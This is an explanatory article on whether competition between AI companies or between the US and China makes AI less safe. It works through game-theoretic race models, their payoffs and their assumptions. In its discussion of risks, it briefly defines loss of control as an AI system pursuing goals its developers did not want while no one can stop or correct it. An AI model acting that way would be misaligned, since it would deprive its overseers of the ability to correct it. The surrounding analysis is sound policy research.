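# Do AI Races Between Developers or States Make AI Less Safe? Models, Evidence and Simulation Exercises

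## What is an AI race, and what does safety mean in one?

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states speed up AI development because their payoff depends on arriving before rivals. The contestants may be companies seeking a market, governments seeking a military lead, or governments and companies working together. The worry is that a developer who stops to test a new system gives rivals time to pass, so under enough pressure everybody tests less, and the chance of an accident or a war goes up. Researchers have argued over this claim at least since 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of it. The claim mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time.

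A race in this sense combines a first-mover prize with a trade-off between speed and care. The prize is the commercial, military or political gain that goes to whoever arrives first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists advantages a company can gain by being early, including patents or secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. The trade-off arises because time and computing power used to check a system can't be used to make it more capable. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains little besides these two parts. Players in pairs repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development.

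Much competition involves no trade-off between safety and winning. In a price war, each firm wants the price cuts to end but is afraid to stop alone. The firms lose profit, and their customers mostly gain. This rivalry may ruin a company, but it gives no one a reason to skip a safety test.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the word "race" for a contest with a definite goal. For them, that goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. The technology usually proposed as the source of such a lead is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Askell and colleagues also allow for a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody wins for good. The broader definition suits a question about safety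 better, since a company in a perpetual race has much the same reason to hurry. The difference does affect the odds of cooperation, because rivals who expect to compete again can reward restraint and punish breaches, which they can't do once a contest has a final winner.

### Three contests

AI companies race one another. In the United States the leading developers include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that all five signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. China has more competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba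 among them. The size of the American lead is uncertain. Chan and Castillo described the gap in September as closing rapidly. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

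States race each other for security or dominance, and the main competitors are the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, but they doubt that China is determined to run the same race.

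States also race through companies they back, and companies make arguments on the state's behalf. OpenAI has argued that some rules on copyrighted material would hurt American prospects against China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. People also cite a company's plans when they argue about national policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against an American moratorium on superintelligence by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

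The remedies for a race depend on which of these contests it is. A government can impose the same safety rule on every company within its borders, so that none gains an advantage over domestic rivals by cutting corners. No authority can impose such a rule on both the United States and China, so a company whose strongest rival is abroad can argue that a domestic safety rule handicaps the nation.

### What could go wrong

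*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing as an amplifier, meaning it makes several separate dangers more likely but is not itself a harm.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Grey and Segerie describe a training run for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which the developers had changed a plus sign to a minus in the reward, the signal that steers training. The resulting model wrote fluently and was as offensive as it could be. The developers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it was over. That mistake did little harm. In the extreme case, called loss of control, a system pursues goals its developers did not want and is so capable that nobody can stop or correct it.

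Misuse is different because the system may work exactly as built while somebody uses it to write malware or design a pathogen. Haste contributes to misuse when developers release a capability before the protections are ready. Insiders can misuse a system too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a state won a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), the few people in charge of that AI would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

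A race could also lead to war between the racers. A government that expects a rival's project to produce a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two of them may misjudge their relative strength and both go to war expecting to win.

These harms call for different protections. Testing lowers the chance of an accident, and guarding a model against theft lowers the chance of misuse, but neither does much to prevent war. A project with excellent control over its systems might even alarm a rival government more than one with poor control, since the rival fears a superweapon that works. A race could therefore make the world more dangerous without changing the risk of accidents.

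### Margin, hazard and who bears it

A developer directly chooses its safety margin, which is the time, testing and protective work it puts between a new capability and its use, beyond the bare minimum. For Askell and colleagues, responsible development includes testing during development, studying social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases slow progress. Gan measures the tradeoff in computing power, since a chip used for safety research cannot train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed gives half its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety.

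The margin is an input, and the result people care about is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard $H$ is 0.12, and the probability of disaster is $1 - e^{-H}$, or about 11 percent. Over three years at the same rate, the probability is about 30 percent.

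A wider margin does not automatically lower the hazard. Gan separates two dangers. The danger from having a model of a given ability in use accrues each month, while the danger from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, accrues with each gain in ability. A developer who slows down spends more months exposed to the danger from models already in use. Delay therefore helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to outweigh that exposure.

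A negative externality is a harm that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who never bought the car. In an AI race, the shared-risk externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and so does not restrain that developer. Suppose three labs have equal amounts at stake and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. A lab that considers only its own payoff will weigh the gains from speed against the danger to its own stake. It therefore counts only a third of the industry's loss and none of the public's.

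### Two games that look alike

Whether rivals can get out of a race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. This makes it stable, but not necessarily good. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, although one friend then has to settle for their second choice.

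In the table, two states, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to present the view they oppose.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Joint racing is its only Nash equilibrium. The result doesn't depend on whether A and B trust each other, because the argument requires only that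 each player know their own payoffs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997).

The game changes if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. The payoff might be lower because the lone racer's lead would not last, or because the system it rushed out might escape its control. If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 2 instead of 0. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. It has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both players prefer joint restraint.

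A state has a positive reason to hold back only if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the lone racer's payoff only to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and the payoff for joint racing to 1. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is true of strict dominance, but racing still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this pattern as a weak prisoner's dilemma.

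Once it is, the choice depends on how far each side trusts the other. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's view, that B holds back. With the payoff lowered to 2, holding back is worth $3p$ to A, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should hold back if $p$ is above two thirds. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, put joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, joint racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. (Their table fits their argument only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) Holding back is then worth $10p$ and racing $2p + (1 - p)$, so the threshold drops to one ninth, and a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, provided $p$ is above that threshold.

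Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. Much of the disagreement about racing is a disagreement about what to write in the four cells.

### The claim as four premises

The claim that AI races make AI less safe rests on four premises:

1. Arriving first pays.
2. Care costs time.
3. Rivals respond to each other.
4. The added danger is shared.

Together they produce what Askell and colleagues, following Armstrong and his co-authors, call a race to the bottom. When one company cuts back on testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so the rivals cut back too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

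Each premise can fail. Arriving first may bring little advantage. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market whose customers and rules are clearer, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can steal a leading model or distil it. The advantage of arriving first therefore has to be checked case by case. It would be largest if AI progress came in sudden leaps that left the next-best system years behind.

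Safety work usually takes time, but some of it pays for itself because customers will pay more for a product they can tell is safe. With AI, they often can't tell. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, also describe its defenders' argument that research on how to control powerful AI may depend on having powerful AI to study. If so, pausing capability work would also slow some of the safety work that the pause was meant to allow time for.

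Speeding up does not make a competitor more reckless if it will go at full speed regardless. A competitor that does respond to its rival's speed may also respond to its restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this when they argue that a state that refrains from racing makes its opponent less likely to race.

Drug makers compete hard to reach the market first, yet their safety standards rarely slip. Askell and colleagues credit regulation, liability and market pressure, which make a company pay for its own failures. Grey and Segerie point to the approval process, which requires extensive safety testing before a drug goes on sale. Similar rules could do a good deal to make AI safer. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it least when the possible disaster is largest.

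## Why would competition make a developer less careful?

A developer that wants its AI to be safe can still cut safety because of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this happens in a model with no regulators, courts or customers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a report, and a journal published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend it.

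### The model

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

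A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Here $e$ is enmity, meaning how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. Two companies on friendly terms would have high enmity if the winner would take the whole market and bankrupt the loser.

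In the model, a team with no rivals would win whatever its score, so it would choose complete safety. All of the model's danger therefore comes from competition.

### Why a close second is dangerous

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. The leader picks a safety level $s$. The runner-up can overtake only by going a little below $s - \Delta$, because it has to make up for its lower capability as well as match the leader's precautions. Its two options are worth:

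- **Standing aside:** $(1 - e)s$, since the leader's AI works with probability $s$ and the runner-up then gets $1 - e$.
- **Undercutting:** just under $s - \Delta$, the probability that its own rushed AI works.

Undercutting pays when $s - \Delta > (1 - e)s$, which simplifies to $es > \Delta$. In words, the runner-up gains by undercutting when enmity times the leader's safety exceeds the leader's lead. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets

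$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if that fraction is above 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is full and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win with just under 0.3. It would prefer a roughly 30 percent chance of success to losing, which would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by dropping every precaution and making a disaster certain. The race then ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

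With half the enmity, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Both teams would still much prefer complete safety, because the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get a payoff of nearly 0.8, so it would not accept 0.5.

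The runner-up never wins in this version of the model, but having it close behind can make the winner more dangerous. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety and still win.

Leads are hard to arrange, but enmity depends partly on how the winner divides the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. If the companies value the donations as much as keeping the money, a pledge of half the profits halves the effective enmity. In the example with full enmity, this raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If they value the donations only half as much as keeping the money, it rises to 0.3. The pledge also has to be believable, and a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to get out of it.

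### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own.

Under complete ignorance, all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than a rival's victory. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and loss balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, again with a ceiling of 1. For a team that knows its own capability $x$ but nobody else's, the same reasoning gives $s = x/(en - e + 1)$.

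The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for a race with $\mu = 2$. At that value, the most skilled possible team's lead over the least skilled is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
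| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because some teams learn that a gamble is worth taking. Cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful. With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows its capability is 0.5 sets its safety at 0.25, but a team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, sets its safety at 1 because it might be the stronger team and have a good chance of winning safely.

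When all capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks if the runner-up is close. When teams know only their own capability, the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ grows. It is much more common for two strong teams to have nearly equal capabilities, so public capabilities tend to make disaster more likely. The reverse can be true when enmity and $\mu$ are both low. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

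In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. This is less true now, since by late 2026 outside observers were estimating the gap between American and Chinese models in months.

### More teams, and the reward for recklessness

In the older model, extra teams make a disaster more likely when capabilities are public or when no team knows any capability, even its own, unless the race is so safe that the risk is zero either way. With public capabilities, more teams mean that the top two are usually closer together. At half enmity and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12 to 27 percent. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. The same change then reduces it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team can win only if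 all five are weak. Gan, using a newer model, also finds that more labs make each lab race harder.

The maximum capability $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is high, differences in skill mostly decide who wins, so a team gains little by being reckless. For two teams with full enmity and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent at $\mu = 1$, 42 percent at $\mu = 2$ and 23 percent at $\mu = 4$. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the teams give up all precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors thought people could do little to change $\mu$, because it depends mostly on the technology. Their one suggestion was to favour lines of research in which carelessness does little to speed up progress.

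### How much depends on the assumptions

These percentages follow from the model's set-up and are not forecasts. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that the results would help make AI development safer if they also held in more realistic models. The results depend heavily on four of the assumptions.

When the highest score always wins, a runner-up is very strongly tempted to take slightly less care than its rival, because doing so can turn certain defeat into certain victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning. In its model, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead nearly decides the race.

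**Each team chooses once and can't go back.** Armstrong and his co-authors describe a gradual race to the bottom, but their model calculates only where it ends. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that a static model leaves out how rivals watch each other and coordinate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can keep adjusting their speed. A low hazard favours racing, a high hazard favours pacing, and at levels in between either can be an equilibrium. The assumption of a single choice is most realistic if AI progress is so sudden that rivals have no time to react.

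**In the model, safety doesn't help a team win.** It makes the prize more likely to be worth having, but it doesn't attract customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market where safety does attract customers. One company sells access to a language model, and competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, build services on it. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages its agency's reputation. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer such errors has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The company that supplies the language model may still spend too little, because the agencies don't pay it for the full benefit.

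Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction about frontier developers. Work that prevents common accidents is hard to separate from work that improves the product, so fierce competition should encourage a good deal of it. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and the companies neglect it. The model's assumption that safety work only slows developers down therefore fits the disasters it describes better than the failures customers see every day.

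**The model assumes that a disaster leaves every developer with nothing.** Extinction would do that, and Bova and colleagues note that an accident could also hit all firms equally if it led to a complete ban on the technology. But many accidents would mainly hurt the company responsible, and a rival that had waited could then take over its customers. Suppose the runner-up gets 0.5 when the leader's AI fails, with the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 1. If the leader's safety is $s$, standing aside is now worth $0.5(1 - s)$ to the runner-up, and undercutting is still worth just under $s - 0.2$. The leader can therefore keep its safety at about 0.47 instead of 0.2 without losing.

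A penalty on whoever causes the disaster has a similar effect. Suppose the team responsible loses as much as it would have gained by winning, so its payoff is $-1$, and the other team again gets 0. If the runner-up undercuts, it succeeds with a probability of about $s - 0.2$ and otherwise loses 1, so undercutting is worth about $2s - 1.4$. Standing aside is worth 0, so undercutting is better only if $s$ is above 0.7, and the leader can set its safety at 0.7.

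Neither change helps if the disaster destroys everyone, because no customers would be left to take over and no court would be left to collect the penalty. A shared disaster also gives a firm less reason to stay out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market has enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

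### When care pays

The penalty in that example represents the pressure from customers, courts and regulators that Askell and colleagues, writing from OpenAI, expect to keep companies careful. Even a company that was certain to be first would spend on safety to the extent that this pressure made it worthwhile. Competition reduces that spending, but the pressure can keep it above some minimum, as it does in the drug industry.

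They expect these forces to be weaker for AI than in most industries. A good reputation for safety brings benefits over years of dealing with the same customers and regulators, so it matters less to a company that hopes to win everything with a single advance. Regulators can't set sensible limits if they can't measure the danger, and developers themselves often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily, so governments may compete to offer the loosest rules. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on any one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

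Where these incentives are not enough, companies need to cooperate to escape a race to the bottom. Askell and her co-authors use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else.

Let $p$ be the probability, in one company's view, that its rival will cooperate. The company's payoffs are $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it alone defects, and $d$ if both defect. It should cooperate if

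$$pa + (1 - p)b > pc + (1 - p)d.$$

Five conditions make this more likely:

- **High trust:** the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate ($p$ is high).
- **Shared upside:** joint care is worth a lot ($a$ is high).
- **Low exposure:** being careful alone costs little ($b$ is not much worse than the alternatives).
- **Low advantage:** exploiting a careful rival gains little ($c$ is low).
- **Shared downside:** joint carelessness is bad for everyone ($d$ is low).

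The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section had $a = 3$, $b = 0$, $c = 4$ and $d = 2$, so a company did better by not cooperating, however much it trusted its rival. A fine of 1.5 for carelessness lowers $c$ to 2.5 and $d$ to 0.5, and a company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. With a fine of 2, any chance that the rival will cooperate is enough. The larger the fine a regulator can impose, the less the companies need to trust each other.

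Companies can also try to change these payoffs. Askell and her co-authors suggest joint safety research, more openness about how each company develops its systems, and rewards for meeting high standards, such as early access to new computing hardware. They compare the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

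A company could also respond to a close rival by dropping out of the race. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. In terms of Armstrong's model, a runner-up that keeps such a promise no longer threatens to win by taking fewer precautions, so the leader can take more. But the runner-up has to decide whether the leader is safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and it would be judging a competitor just when it was about to lose.

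## When is racing the best answer to a rival who races?

In the static model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams can't respond in kind to a rival's recklessness or restraint. Three models published between 2019 and 2026 let players do so over time. In all three, racing is often the best response to a rival who races, but the models differ on when two careful rivals can stay careful.

### Copying whoever does best

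*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of AI developers who race in pairs. In a later laboratory experiment, people played a version of this race.

A race has $W$ steps, and a developer that takes precautions completes one step per round. A developer that skips them moves faster, completing $s$ steps per round. Whoever finishes first wins a prize $B$, and developers that finish together share it. Each round also brings some income from the market, minus a small cost for any precautions taken. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability $p$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

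From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the first is to copy what the other does. Conduct that earns well therefore spreads, even though the developers don't work out a best strategy.

Suppose the prize is so large and so close that the market income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Two careful developers finish after $W$ rounds and get half the prize each, or $B/2W$ per round. Two reckless developers finish after $W/s$ rounds, so they earn $s$ times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability $1 - p$. Both are better off being careful if $1 > s(1 - p)$, which gives

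$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

That is the conduct developers would choose for everyone, but it may not be the conduct that spreads. A reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, which is worth $2s(1 - p)$ on the same scale, and the careful one gets nothing. If half the population is careful, each developer meets both kinds equally often. A careful developer then earns 1 against its own kind and 0 against the other, while a reckless one earns $s(1 - p)$ and $2s(1 - p)$. Careful conduct does better, and is more likely to take over the population, if $1 > 3s(1 - p)$, or

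$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. The table gives the payoffs at that speed for four levels of danger.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both reckless | Reckless against a careful rival | Careful against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
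| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

At 60 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, so recklessness spreads. At 70 percent it is an assurance game, because a developer with a careful rival now does better by being careful too. Recklessness is still more likely to take over, because a careful developer with a reckless rival gets nothing. At 90 percent caution is more likely to take over.

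In every row, it is better to be reckless against a reckless rival, because a small chance of keeping half the prize is worth more than certain defeat. Greater danger changes only the best reply to a careful rival, and with it the conduct that tends to spread.

Below a 33 percent chance of disaster, two reckless developers do better in the model than two cautious ones. They get the prize in two thirds of the time that cautious developers need, and at a 20 percent chance of disaster the faster payoff more than makes up for the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would reduce welfare in this range, and that rules are needed only between the two thresholds. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Suppose a disaster also causes the public a loss of 2 for each developer, in the units of the table. At a 20 percent chance, recklessness is then worth $1.2 - 0.4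 = 0.8$ per developer, and caution is better. The case for speed therefore applies only to disasters that mainly hurt the developers.

The two thresholds stay the same if a disaster hits both developers, whoever caused it, because a careful developer who has lost the race has no prize left to lose. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because one reckless entrant is enough to beat all the careful ones.

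The model also includes developers who start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This strategy helps little in a short race, because a reckless rival gains a head start in the first round and wins the prize. In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much and losing the first round does little harm, so developers who reciprocate can do well.

Reciprocating developers can even be so careful that they earn less. In the paper's example of a long race, each round brings an income of 4 to share, and precautions cost each careful developer 1. If nobody ever catches the reckless developers, the population would earn more by skipping safety whenever the chance of disaster is below 50 percent, but reciprocal caution tends to spread once that chance exceeds 25 percent. This result comes partly from the payoff table's odd assumption that a reciprocating developer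 never suffers a disaster against a reckless rival, even though it skips precautions in every round after the first. In a variant where disasters hit both sides, the threshold for caution to spread rises from 25 to 50 percent and the mismatch disappears.

These thresholds all assume that any developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers on networks instead. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. On networks where a few developers had many rivals and most had few, recklessness became much less common in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on the few developers with many rivals, whose conduct influences everyone else's.

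Learning by imitation suits an industry with many firms and many contests better than it suits frontier AI, which has only a few developers, who may not get a second race to learn from. These developers also plan ahead, and can slow down because they expect a rival to respond.

### Slowing down, with the option of speeding up again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government telling them to. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development.

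Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard that can increase with its distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ per unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate $\beta$ per unit of its rival's, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

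Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both slow from full speed to $g$, each gives up $(1 - g)\alpha$ of profit growth. Each also gains $(1 - g)\beta$, because its rival is advancing more slowly too. The net cost of slowing down together is therefore

$$(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta),$$

and it is worth paying if the hazard it avoids is at least that large.

A leader that slows down alone loses the full $(1 - g)\alpha$, because its rival doesn't slow down. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than this loss. A firm that is level with a racing rival, or behind it, can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead.

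These two costs divide the possible hazards into three regions. In the paper's main example, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The table gives the effective hazard, the constant rate at which a race would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, rising rate.

| Effective hazard | Is constant racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
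|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

In the low region, no threat can deter the firms from racing, because each can guarantee itself the value of a race by racing. In the high region, a leader would slow down for a while even if it knew that its rival never would.

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 (in arbitrary units of time), two level firms at the safety threshold both prefer pacing, because pacing forever is worth 0.40 times the current rate of profit and racing forever is worth 0.345. If one firm instead has a small lead and slows to the speed of safety progress, the other catches up. If the other firm then slows down too, the leader's restraint is worth 0.37. If the other firm keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for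 a short period of safety and gets only 0.340, which is less than it would have got by racing from the start.

The middle region is $(1 - g)\beta$ wide. If rivals did not hurt each other's profits, the region would vanish, and the firms would race or pace based only on the danger. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits, the wider the range of hazards at which two firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

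In this region, both firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the safe speed. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who races.

A higher hazard favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, since the firms then have to slow down less. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the leader doesn't get as far above the threshold. If the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

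Where the firms start also matters. A leader already far above the safety threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth and facing the hazard throughout. It therefore prefers to keep racing, even in the equilibrium where firms pace whenever they can. This makes pacing easier to begin before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

So far we have assumed that each firm can see how advanced the other is. In reality, AI companies have internal models that they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a delay $L$ between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm that starts racing therefore builds a lead of $(1 - g)L$ before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

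The firms can't sustain pacing at a low hazard, whatever the delay, and can always sustain it at a high one. In between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Firms that expect a higher hazard can therefore keep pacing despite more secrecy. They could also shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

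The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would choose to pace even when the hazard was lower.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models how far two firms push a technology before they stop. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can't start again. Only building more advanced technology creates danger, so once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

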